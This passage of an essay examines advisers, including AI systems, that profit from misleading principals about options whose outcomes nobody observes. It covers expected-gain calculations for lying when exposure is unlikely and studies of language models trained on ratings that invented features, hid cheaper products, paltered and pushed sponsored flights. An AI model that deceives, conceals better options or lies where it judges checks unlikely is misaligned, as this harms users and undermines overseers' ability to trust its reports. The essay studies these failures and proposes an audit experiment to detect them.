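But the forecaster might refuse to take part. If he thinks the mayor would book the hall without a forecast, he will want at least 9 to give her one. The cheapest scheme that guarantees his cooperation pays him 9 if she chooses the park and nothing if she chooses the hall. He then gets 9 either way, so he has no reason to lie, but no financial reason to forecast carefully. In general, the principal may have to pay as much as the difference between what the adviser gets from its favourite and least favourite decisions. Boutilier therefore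 recommends advisers who want much the same thing as the principal, or whose stake is small compared with the principal's.

Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between 6 and 9, and deducts 6. If it is 9, the forecaster still gains 3 by getting the hall booked, and will lie if the true chance of rain is between about 33 and 50 per cent. The deduction has removed the worst lies, and those that remain do the mayor less harm because they are about days when she would have been close to indifferent anyway. She could reduce them further by penalising errors more heavily near 50 per cent, where a small lie can change her decision. Keeping the 50 per cent threshold secret would also help, but a forecaster who could guess it roughly would still have some reason to exaggerate.

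### A stake in the decision and an unseen outcome

The mayor can see whether the forecast was right whatever she books, because her booking doesn't affect the weather. The principal in the three-project case lacks this advantage. Boutilier notes that Othman and Sandholm, and later Chen and Kash, allowed each decision to have its own uncertain outcome, which the principal observes only after taking that decision. His own model leaves this difficulty out.

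A conflict of interest and an unseen counterfactual outcome are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A weather forecaster may have a stake in the decision that depends on his forecast, but anyone can check the forecast against the weather. An adviser with no stake in project A may still recommend it over project B because A is easier to predict, and nobody will see what B would have paid.

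When the two problems occur together, even a tiny stake makes lying worthwhile. The forecaster needed a kickback of more than 4 because his lie worsened his expected score. An adviser that understates B to get the principal to take A loses nothing on its score, so a commission of a penny would be enough.

Solving one problem may leave the other in place. If the principal knows the commission on A and deducts it, the adviser again cares only about its score, and an adviser scored by squared error still prefers A. Giving the adviser a share of what the project pays would correct the preference for predictable projects, but the extra it earns from C has to exceed the commission on A. A 1 per cent share is worth 0.60 with A and 0.95 with C, so the adviser would still prefer A if the commission were above 0.35. To overcome a commission of 7, the principal would have to offer more than 20 per cent,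 which would cost it over 19 if the adviser recommended C. If the principal knew the size of the commission, it could pay the 1 per cent share and deduct the commission. The adviser would then prefer C at little cost to the principal, but would still have no reason to forecast accurately.

### Earning trust on one claim and spending it on another

Most principals don't know what their adviser stands to gain, so they rely on trust. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a single exchange between a well-informed sender and a receiver who wants something different. They found that the sender in effect gives only a range that contains the truth.

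Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives even a selfish adviser a reason to be honest for a while, and Sobel uses it to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But he also describes situations in which an adviser benefits from using up a good reputation. In the usual pattern, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise it, the adviser builds trust early and exploits it later, which destroys it.

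That last step requires the principal to discover the deception. If the adviser uses its reputation to pass off a false claim about a rejected option, the principal sees no outcome that contradicts the claim, so the adviser can use the same trust again next year.

A good record can make it more likely that an adviser is dishonest. Suppose a principal thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be honest and able, dishonest and able, or honest and incompetent. Able advisers correctly predict how the followed option will turn out 90 per cent of the time, and incompetent ones 50 per cent. The dishonest adviser lies only about rejected options. After five correct predictions out of five, the chance that the adviser is incompetent falls from 33 per cent to 3 per cent, while the chance that the adviser is dishonest rises from 33 per cent to 49 per cent. The principal now has good reason to trust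 the next forecast about a followed option, but still has no evidence about whether an able adviser is lying about the rejected ones.

A dishonest adviser may escape exposure even when everyone can see the outcomes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's theory to insiders and market gurus whose private information is imperfect. An honest guru will sometimes be wrong, so the public can't be sure that a wrong one was lying. Benabou and Laroque show that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

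### When a lie pays

A simple calculation shows why the same adviser might be honest about some things and not others. Suppose it gains G from a false claim that nobody exposes, and loses L, mostly in future business, if someone does. If the chance of exposure is q, its average profit from lying is

(1 − q)G − qL

This is positive when q is less than G/(G + L). With G = 100 and L = 900, lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. (This assumes that the adviser forfeits the gain when someone exposes the lie. If it keeps the gain, the limit is G/L, or about 11 per cent.)

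With those values, and some invented chances of exposure, the adviser's position might look like this:

| Subject of the false claim | Chance of exposure | Average profit from lying |
|---|---|---|
| How the followed option will turn out | 30 per cent | −200 |
| Whether the adviser knows of anything better | 5 per cent | 50 |
| How a rejected option would have turned out | 2 per cent | 80 |

A purely calculating adviser would tell the truth about the option people choose and lie about the rest. Its honesty about the chosen option would also make the lies less likely to be discovered, because a good record makes people less inclined to investigate.

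The loss L grows as the adviser becomes more trusted, which should make the adviser more careful. If L rises to 9,900 and G stays at 100, lying benefits the adviser only when the chance of exposure is below 1 per cent. But a trusted adviser also gets to advise on bigger decisions, so G may rise too. If both are ten times their original size, the threshold for the chance of exposure is still 10 per cent. And if there is no chance of exposure, no amount of future business will deter the lie.

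An adviser that has been honest about dozens of small decisions may still lie about one large enough to justify the risk. If that decision offers a gain of 2,700 and L is still 900, the adviser gains on average by lying, even with a 70 per cent chance of exposure. An adviser whose contract is about to end has less future business to lose, so L falls and lying becomes more attractive even on ordinary decisions.

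### Failures that look like bad luck

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems that report their confidence. A software engineer can write each new feature herself or pay an AI agent to do it, which first reports its chance of success. She sees how well the agent does only if she gives it the work. A dishonest agent tries to collect as many fees as possible, and it is paid even when it fails.

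Suppose a working feature is worth 100 to the engineer, writing it herself takes effort she values at 40, and the agent charges 20. She should use the agent only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. The agent knows whether its chance is 90 per cent or 50 per cent. If it claims 90 when the true chance is 50, it gets the fee and she loses 30 on average compared with doing the work herself.

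Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the engineer were sure that every report was honest, she would attribute each failure to the 10 per cent failure rate that honest agents also have. The agent could then exaggerate without its failures damaging its reputation, so it would.

The agent can also hide its failings by sounding less confident than it is. If the engineer then does the work herself, she learns nothing about how well the agent would have done it. Arghal and colleagues find that this understatement happens only when the user believes most agents are dishonest.

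These results depend on the fee. An agent that received nothing for a failed feature would have less reason to claim 90 per cent, but the engineer in this model can't change how it gets paid. The model also covers only two periods, and the second represents the whole future. There is some evidence that real systems respond to such incentives. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

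### Scores that count only detected lies

Many principals judge honesty by a published score instead of assessing it themselves. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) study an online seller of refurbished phones. When a phone is faulty, the seller can admit it or call the phone excellent. Every admission improves the seller's score, but a lie lowers the score only if someone detects and reports it.

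If the seller lies about a proportion u of the faulty phones, and buyers detect a proportion d of the lies, the score settles around

(1 − u) / (1 − u + ud)

For a seller who lies about half of the faulty phones, this gives:

| Lies that buyers detect | Score for honesty |
|---|---|
| All | 50 per cent |
| Half | 67 per cent |
| One in ten | 91 per cent |
| One in a hundred | 99 per cent |

Buyers can correct a seller's score if they know what share of lies goes undetected. If they know that only one lie in ten is detected, they can work back from a score of 91 to the true figure of 50, and Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that the seller then gains nothing by managing the score. The correction gets harder as detection becomes rarer. When buyers detect one lie in a hundred, a seller who is honest about 90 per cent of the faulty phones scores 99.9 and one who is honest about half scores 99.0. Telling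 them apart would take a long record and a very good estimate of how often buyers miss a lie. An adviser's lies about rejected options are also detected very rarely, if at all.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin also ask whether a dishonest seller would alternate between building trust and exploiting it. If the score changes slowly, no such cycle earns more than keeping the score at one well-chosen level. The seller does best with a steady mixture of honesty and lies, so a principal watching for a sudden change in behaviour might never see one. Cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal. An adviser whose clients occasionally face an unusually large decision seems more like the seasonal seller, but the model doesn't cover that kind of advice.

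### Predictions that agree with the known facts

A principal can check an adviser's predictions against facts the principal already has. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) argue in *Friend or Foe* that this is not enough to discipline an AI system whose aims may be opposed to those of its users.

In their example, doctors know that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. They also know of a characteristic that divides patients into a group of 40 per cent and a group of 60 per cent, but don't know how it relates to the treatment. They ask the AI. Suppose the truth is that the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, but the AI reports this instead:

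| | Patients per 100 | Truth: share who benefit | AI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 40 | All | None |
| Larger group | 60 | None | Two-thirds |

Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report is consistent with everything the doctors know. They treat the larger group and help nobody. If each correct treatment scores 1 and each mistaken one scores −1, their total is −60 per hundred patients. It would have been 40 with an honest report and zero if they had treated nobody.

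The false report works because the doctors have checked only an average, and many different claims about the two groups imply the same average. More data would let the doctors rule out more false reports, but they are asking the AI because they don't have data on the new characteristic.

Fudenberg and Liang consider a single decision, with an AI that is either wholly on the doctors' side or wholly against them. If the doctors consulted the AI again about more patients, they would already have noticed that nobody in the larger group got better. The outcomes would therefore reveal this particular lie, even though it was consistent with the data the doctors had at the start.

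A more careful lie could pass both. Suppose the characteristic divides every hundred patients into groups of 10, 30 and 60, and the treatment works for everyone in the first two groups and nobody in the third. The AI truthfully reports that the treatment works for all of the first 10, but says it works for only a third of each of the other groups. That makes 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 patients, which again matches the known figure. The doctors treat the 10, who all recover as the AI predicted. Another 30 patients go without a treatment that would have worked, and no result shows that the AI was wrong about them.

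The doctors can reduce the harm a hostile AI could do by limiting how many patients its report can affect, but this also limits how much an honest AI can help. In the original example, the doctors could weight the best and worst cases by how likely they think the AI is to be on their side. They should then use its report in full only if they think the chance that it is hostile is below one-third, and ignore it completely if they think that chance is above one-half.

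### What greater ability changes

An adviser doesn't have to be especially clever to do any of this. Mechanics and dentists can profit from knowing things their customers don't. But an adviser that knows and understands more could exploit its position in more ways.

A more able adviser can see more options that the principal can't. Suppose projects' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the principal knows of four. The best of the four is worth 80 on average. If an adviser knows of nine, including those four, the best is worth 90 on average, and if it knows of 99, the best is worth 99. The more able adviser could therefore add 19 on average to the value of the principal's best project, instead of 10, but it could also hide that much more value from the principal. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, as with some investments or discoveries, the difference could be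 much larger.

A more able adviser is also better at telling which of its claims people will check. Suppose the earlier adviser, which gains from lying when the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent, faces people who can expose a fifth of all false claims. If it can't tell which ones, it faces a 20 per cent chance each time, so it always tells the truth. Suppose it then learns to sort its claims into two equal groups, one with a 38 per cent chance of exposure and the other with a 2 per cent chance. The average is still 20 per cent, but each lie in the second group now brings an expected gain of 80. With the same aims and the same checks, the adviser goes from never lying to lying half the time.

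Good behaviour from a less able adviser may be poor evidence that a more able one with the same aims will behave well. The less able adviser may have been honest only because it couldn't tell when lying was safe.

Predicting what the principal will believe helps the adviser in a similar way. In the earlier example, the principal was sure that B was worth at least 70, so any lower forecast would have made the adviser less credible. An adviser that had worked out what the principal knew would forecast 70 and attract no suspicion, while one that had to guess might reveal its dishonesty by forecasting 50.

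A more persuasive adviser is more likely to get the effect it wants from a lie. It may also be able to talk the principal out of seeking a second opinion, which lowers q, or explain away a false claim that comes to light, which lowers L. If a good explanation cuts the loss from 900 to 300, the adviser gains on average by lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent, rather than below 10 per cent. How persuasive current AI systems are is an empirical question.

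However, an able adviser with its own aims may still be better than a less able one or none. Suppose the principal would have chosen project A, which has an expected value of 60. An adviser who earns a commission on B hides C and steers the principal to B, which has an expected value of 80. The principal is better off despite being deceived. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to an AI system whose values differ moderately from one's own, provided the system is accurate enough. Delegating every decision requires nearly perfect agreement in values, because the principal can no longer choose the kinds of problem where the difference does little harm.

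### How a trained system could come to respond to these incentives

Unlike a human adviser, an AI system gets any aims it has from the people who build it, or from side effects of how they build it. In the simplest case, a company that sells project A deliberately trains its system to recommend A. The company may also train the system to do so unintentionally. Arghal and colleagues point out that developers commonly tune language models on human feedback, and that studies have found this can make the models manipulative or sycophantic. A system tuned to keep users coming back might learn to recommend whatever brings them back.

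Even if nobody trained a system to prefer an option, it might still learn to steer decisions to improve its score. Hudson's four routes to this, discussed earlier, have different requirements.

An adviser could arrive at the false forecast of 50 for B by searching through possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Unless something rules that forecast out, the search will choose it, because getting the principal to take A avoids any expected penalty. Developers might build in the search, but a system might also learn to search during training without anyone intending it.

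Selection can happen during development as well as when principals choose advisers. In population-based training, developers train many versions and keep those that score best, and competition between companies can have the same effect. Suppose one version in ten happens to favour predictable options, and that 90 per cent of such versions survive each round, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The versions that favour predictable options will make up 46 per cent of the survivors after five rounds and 86 per cent after ten.

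Hudson's third route starts from a system trained only on historical data. During that training, learning to predict well is equivalent to learning to aim for a good score. The two differ only once the system knows that people act on its forecasts. The fourth route is a change in how developers build powerful systems, after which reassuring facts about current training might no longer apply.

All four routes lead to a system that aims for a good score. They don't explain why it would favour a particular product or outcome for its own sake. To explain that, one would have to look at what its developers rewarded.

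### Reasons to expect honest advice anyway

A capable adviser need not have bad intentions. A brilliant doctor may use her knowledge entirely for her patients' benefit, and an AI system that wanted only the best for the principal would use its greater ability to find better options and explain them more clearly. In the calculation above, G would be zero for such an adviser.

This objection depends on somebody having got the adviser's aims right, and when nobody can check the advice, those aims have to be very nearly right. If there is no chance of exposure, any gain makes lying worthwhile. The requirement is less strict if the adviser also dislikes lying in itself. An adviser that would gain 80 on average from a false claim, but would give up 100 to avoid making it, would be honest without any checks. But its dislike of lying might not stop it from leaving out a better option.

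A second objection is that a system trained only on past data gets no reward for steering, because its forecasts can't change the past. This is a good argument about the training itself, but it stops applying once developers update the system using the results of its own advice, because the system is then scored only on the projects it persuaded people to take. Even without updates, the argument assumes that the system has learned to predict rather than to aim for good scores, and Hudson's third route calls that assumption into question. The system could also learn to steer from the past data without being rewarded for it, if the data were written by human advisers who regularly disparaged the options they didn't want and the system learned to imitate them.

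Honesty may also carry over from claims that people check to claims that they don't. Few honest people work out the odds of exposure before they speak, and a system that has learned to say what it believes about the options people choose might do the same about the ones they reject. Checks would then be far more useful than they look, since a few could keep the adviser honest about everything.

The argument depends on the adviser learning a general habit of saying what it believes. The adviser could instead learn to say what it believes only about the option the principal is going to take. Both habits produce the same record, because only followed options have outcomes, so the principal can't tell which habit the adviser has by checking claims about those options, however many it checks. The general habit is simpler, which may make it more likely to be learned. But the narrower one isn't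 hard to learn either, at least for an adviser that gains from it, because the adviser usually knows which option it is about to recommend.

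## Experiments with language models that give advice

In a simulated shop, the experimenter knows what every product is worth and can therefore check whether an adviser is honest about the options people reject.

### What shoppers learn before they rate the adviser

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shop of this kind. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has each product's price and eight of its features. The customer can't see the features, or sometimes the prices, and has to ask about them. The customer then buys one product or none and rates the chatbot.

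Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, to earn good ratings. A larger model played the customers. What the customers knew when they gave their ratings depended on the type of feedback:

| Type of feedback | What the customer learns before rating |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Nothing beyond the conversation |
| Partial hindsight | Whether the product they bought meets the requirement |
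| Oracle hindsight | The full facts, including those about the other products |

The study compares raters who see only the outcome of the chosen option with raters who see everything. It measures the customer's real benefit on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

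With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7b learned to earn ratings of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' real benefit fell to −0.71. They would have done much better to buy nothing. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. With partial hindsight, its ratings were lower, at 0.41, but the real benefit rose to 0.18.

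Liang and colleagues then tried two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 human participants:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the purchase (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

Straight after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. The difference appeared only when buyers found out whether the product met their requirement. (Liang and colleagues call the return rate "regret", but it measures disappointment with the purchase. A buyer who was happy with a suitable television might still have missed a cheaper one.)

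### The dishwasher that nobody mentioned

Checking the followed option clearly helped, but it is harder to tell whether checking only that option teaches a model to mislead customers about the others. Liang and colleagues say that partial hindsight reduces the gap between ratings and real benefit, and that oracle hindsight aligns the two. However, they present the oracle results only as graphs, which don't separate hidden options from other faults.

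They also print one conversation that shows how partial hindsight can fail. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see any prices. The chatbot's list included two with adjustable racks, priced at 950 and 770 dollars. The model trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the 950-dollar machine met the requirement. After buying it, the customer could see that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The customer never learned that the other machine would have met the requirement for 180 dollars less.

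Liang and colleagues explain that partial hindsight doesn't include observations of the other products, and so may still encourage a model to conceal or lie about prices. That is plausible, but one conversation can't establish it. The model trained on immediate feedback also left out the 770-dollar machine, at least in the shortened conversation they print, so partial hindsight may have failed to correct the omission rather than caused it.

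Their measure of benefit also penalizes hiding cheaper products only lightly. The customer who paid 950 dollars scores 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1, whereas a customer who buys an unsuitable machine scores −1. A model could therefore hide cheaper products quite often and still score far better than one that invents features.

There is some evidence that the model also became more honest outside the shop. On a group of tests for made-up facts, the original Llama-3-8b scored an average of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the version trained with partial hindsight and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. This gives some support to the hope that a model that learns to be honest where people check will also be honest elsewhere. But the model had nothing to gain by misleading anyone on these tests, so they are easier than the case of an adviser with a stake in the answer.

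### True statements that mislead

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on people's ratings. When the reward was an imperfect measure of correctness, the models learned to persuade evaluators that their work was correct even when it was wrong.

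Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers and working programs. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators said they were unsure. Better answers therefore didn't reliably get higher ratings, which is a problem for anyone who chooses advisers by how convincing they sound.

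Later work has looked more closely at how models mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, returned to the simulated shop and controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. Sometimes its list said that the product had the feature the customer wanted, sometimes that it didn't, and sometimes nothing either way. They then counted how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

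| What the chatbot's list said | Before training on ratings | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 per cent | 97.8 per cent |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 per cent | 84.5 per cent |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 per cent | 67.9 per cent |

Buying the product would expose the false claims, but this model's ratings came before any purchase, so exaggeration cost it nothing.

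To find out whether training had merely confused the model, the researchers compared its claims with its apparent beliefs. They measured these beliefs by asking about the same facts in a multiple-choice question and recording the probability the model gave each answer. Their index is 0 if the model's claims follow these probabilities perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training on ratings raised the index by about 0.29. The model still had much of the information, but its claims depended less on it.

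This does not show an intention to deceive, because a model that had learned to praise every product, whatever it believed, would also score close to 1. The researchers borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth. That term fits what they measured better than "lying" does.

*Machine Bullshit* also examines paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser reports a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Before training on ratings, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's real benefit. After training, the drop was 0.89, which made paltering the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. Unsupported claims were associated with a drop of 0.58 before training and 0.53 after.

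Part of the harm may come from the product being unsuitable rather than from the chatbot's wording. A chatbot has more to gloss over when a product is unsuitable, and customers who buy such a product would do worse whatever the chatbot said. The paltering labels are also uncertain. Another language model assigned them, and although it agreed with the majority of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, the judges often disagreed with one another.

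In a further test, the researchers told models to serve both the user and an institution with interests of its own. Misleading talk increased in every model they tried. For GPT-4o-mini, paltering rose by 9.7 per cent and unsupported claims by 26.1 per cent. The instructions created the conflict of interest in this test, whereas the models in the shop had learned to mislead from the ratings alone.

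### Underselling the other books

A seller who wants to promote one product can also make the others sound dull. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each reader chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and, in some conditions, told the chatbot to steer readers towards them.

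| Condition | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 per cent | 35.1 per cent |
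| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

The last column shows what share of the books a reader suspected were in fact sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias were counted as zero. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was too small to rule out chance, so the labels may not have protected anyone.

The persuading chatbots rarely made things up, but they praised sponsored books almost every time. They attached caveats or warnings to other books far more often than to sponsored ones, a gap of 55 percentage points, and gave other books perfunctory descriptions more often too, a gap of 42 points. Of the eleven tactics the researchers counted, these two ways of underselling other books best predicted whether a reader chose a sponsored one.

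This looks much like the advice to forecast 50 for project B. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the study can't show that the caveats caused the choices. Praise might matter just as much, but there were too few conversations without it to compare. The models had also been instructed to sell, and as far as anyone can tell, they didn't undersell the other books on the grounds that nobody would check those claims.

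The study clearly shows that the chatbot steered readers, but it can't measure regret. Comparing the persuading chatbot with the neutral one suggests that persuasion changed which book at least a third of readers chose. Since the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, some of those readers may have liked their book just as much as the one they would have chosen otherwise.

Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether they would rather keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, and the researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But a reader comparing a book with a dollar learns nothing about the books they turned down. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions.

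### A flight at twice the price

The loss is easier to measure with flights. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the role of a travel assistant on a website with sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model had two flights to choose from on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700.

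Ten of the models were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The other two, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 53.0 per cent. At the midpoints of the price ranges, the sponsored flight costs 750 dollars more, so users who followed the open-weight models' advice would overpay by about 350 dollars on average.

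In another version, the user asked by name to book the cheaper airline. The open-weight models brought up the sponsored alternative in 42 per cent of cases, and in 72 per cent of those they didn't clearly say that it was sponsored. In a third version, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted a payday lender in 95.8 per cent of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so every time. These last figures come from a simple keyword count, which doesn't measure how strongly the models recommended a loan or whether they also suggested something better.

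Maier and colleagues also tried having the user ask for a neutral comparison table first. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and from 53.0 per cent to zero for the other two, probably because it is hard to recommend the more expensive flight once the user has seen both prices. But there were only two flights, so the table could hardly leave one out. With a hundred flights, a user couldn't tell whether the table included the best one.

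The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Maier and colleagues repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026), which found that most of 23 models favoured the sponsored flight. The repetition first gave a rate of only 4.7 per cent, because the model used to classify the answers ran out of space before it could output a classification. After the researchers fixed such errors, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent in the original study. They suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

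### Choosing which question to ask

A shopping assistant can also steer a customer by leaving out a question. Suppose a sponsored laptop has the longest battery life, a rival is the lightest, and the customer cares most about weight. The assistant asks only whether the customer prefers long battery life or a bright screen. The customer truthfully answers "battery life", and the assistant recommends the sponsored laptop, which is the right choice given everything the customer told it.

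*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this tactic in a synthetic shopping test. The assistant tends to ask about whatever the sponsored product does best, and a recommender that faithfully follows the answers can still pick an inferior product. The test includes cases where the sponsored product really is the best choice, so not every sponsored recommendation counts as a failure. The test doesn't measure how much real shoppers lose, and a real customer might tell the assistant that a feature it didn't ask about, such as weight, matters more.

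This is harder to detect than an omitted product, because an auditor who compared the final recommendation with the customer's stated preferences would find nothing wrong. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask what else the customer cared about.

### How persuasive the models are

An adviser that misdescribes an option gains nothing unless the principal believes the description. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people often would. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again.

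Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

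The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

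This suggests that a principal who reads a long, detailed case against project B may be unable to tell which parts are false. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on policy ratings fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. Such a decline would do little to help someone who had chosen a project straight after the conversation.

But the researchers studied persuaders rather than advisers and assigned each one a position to argue, so the study doesn't show whether a model would choose to mislead someone who asked for help. It also doesn't measure whether people made better or worse decisions. Participants had little at stake, and someone choosing the biggest investment of the decade would probably check more carefully.

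### A direct test

These experiments show that models can steer people in each of the ways described earlier, but not whether a model would do so *because* nobody sees the outcomes of the other options. To test that, an experimenter would have to change only what the model expects people to check.

The experimenter could write files on several hundred decisions, each with a handful of projects, and draw the outcome of every project in advance. The model would read the files, forecast the projects it chose to mention, and recommend one. A simple program could play the principal and take the option with the best reported prospects. Since the experimenter knows the odds on every project, the regret is easy to calculate. In each run, the instructions would include one of these statements about checking:

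| What the model is told | Where a model that exploits unchecked claims would mislead |
|---|---|
| Reviewers will check every project in the files | Nowhere |
| Reviewers will check only the project the principal takes | Rejected and omitted options |
| Reviewers will check only the projects the principal doesn't take | The followed option |

The last condition is unrealistic, but it helps avoid mistaking carelessness for exploitation. A model might become careless whenever it is told that reviewers will check less. But carelessness would be a poor explanation if the model's errors moved to the followed option when only the other projects would be checked.

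The experiment also has to give the model an incentive, so the instructions in half of the runs could mention a sponsor with an interest in project A. If the model understated B or left out C mainly when it had a sponsor and only the followed option would be checked, that would be strong evidence that it was exploiting the lack of a check on the other options. To test for a preference for predictable projects, the experimenter could replace the sponsor with a score for accurate forecasts. The shops above can't be used to test for this preference, because their products don't have uncertain payoffs.

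A model may also leave out C because it misjudged C. The experimenter can check by giving a fresh copy of the model the same files but no sponsor, and asking it to value every project. If the fresh copy values C at 95 and the adviser never mentions C, the adviser probably didn't leave it out because it misjudged it.

The wording "nobody will check the other projects" could sound like an invitation to cheat, so it would be better to describe the review procedure in the same neutral tone in every condition. The experiment also has to be fairly large. If a model omits the best project in 20 per cent of cases under full checking and 30 per cent under partial checking, the experimenter needs about 290 different decisions in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

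Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might be honest or might not believe that the experimenter would leave anything unchecked.

None of the experiments above varied what the researchers told the model about checking. *RLHS* comes closest, because it varied what the raters saw during training. Liang and colleagues could get much closer to an answer by counting how often the models trained with partial and oracle hindsight hid a cheaper suitable product from customers who couldn't see the prices. If training with partial hindsight leads models to conceal information, the model trained that way should hide the cheaper product more often than the one trained with oracle hindsight.

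## What a long record can and cannot reveal

Unlike an experimenter, who can fix the outcome of every project in advance, a principal has only the adviser's record. The principal might hope that a long enough record would expose a poor or dishonest adviser.

A longer record reduces the effect of luck, but only for the options the principal takes. If the principal has taken A a thousand times on the adviser's recommendation, the adviser's claim that B succeeds half the time is no better tested than it was on the first day.

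Judges face the same difficulty when they decide on bail, because keeping someone in jail may prevent a crime or may burden a person who would have committed none (Koch and Imai, 2025, *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*).

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even when everyone can see every outcome, a good forecasting record is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) showed that if a test never rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it, whatever the outcomes are.

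*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of how an ignorant forecaster can pass a test. The forecaster must give a probability for every possible sequence of ten yes-or-no events. There are 1,024 sequences, and the principal's benchmark is coin tossing, which gives each a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster passes if it gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible, and give each of the others 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

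A principal can sometimes block such tricks by accepting only forecasts that fit a theory of how the events come about, and Pomatto works out which theories are restrictive enough. A principal can also compare two forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, found a test that can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities within a fixed number of observations. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that the exception is when the ignorant forecaster's predictions are close to the informed one's anyway.

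Both forecasters in that test predict the same events, and everyone sees what happens. Babichenko asks whether two parties can still be compared when each recommends an option and we see the outcome of only one party's choice.

### An adviser and a rival

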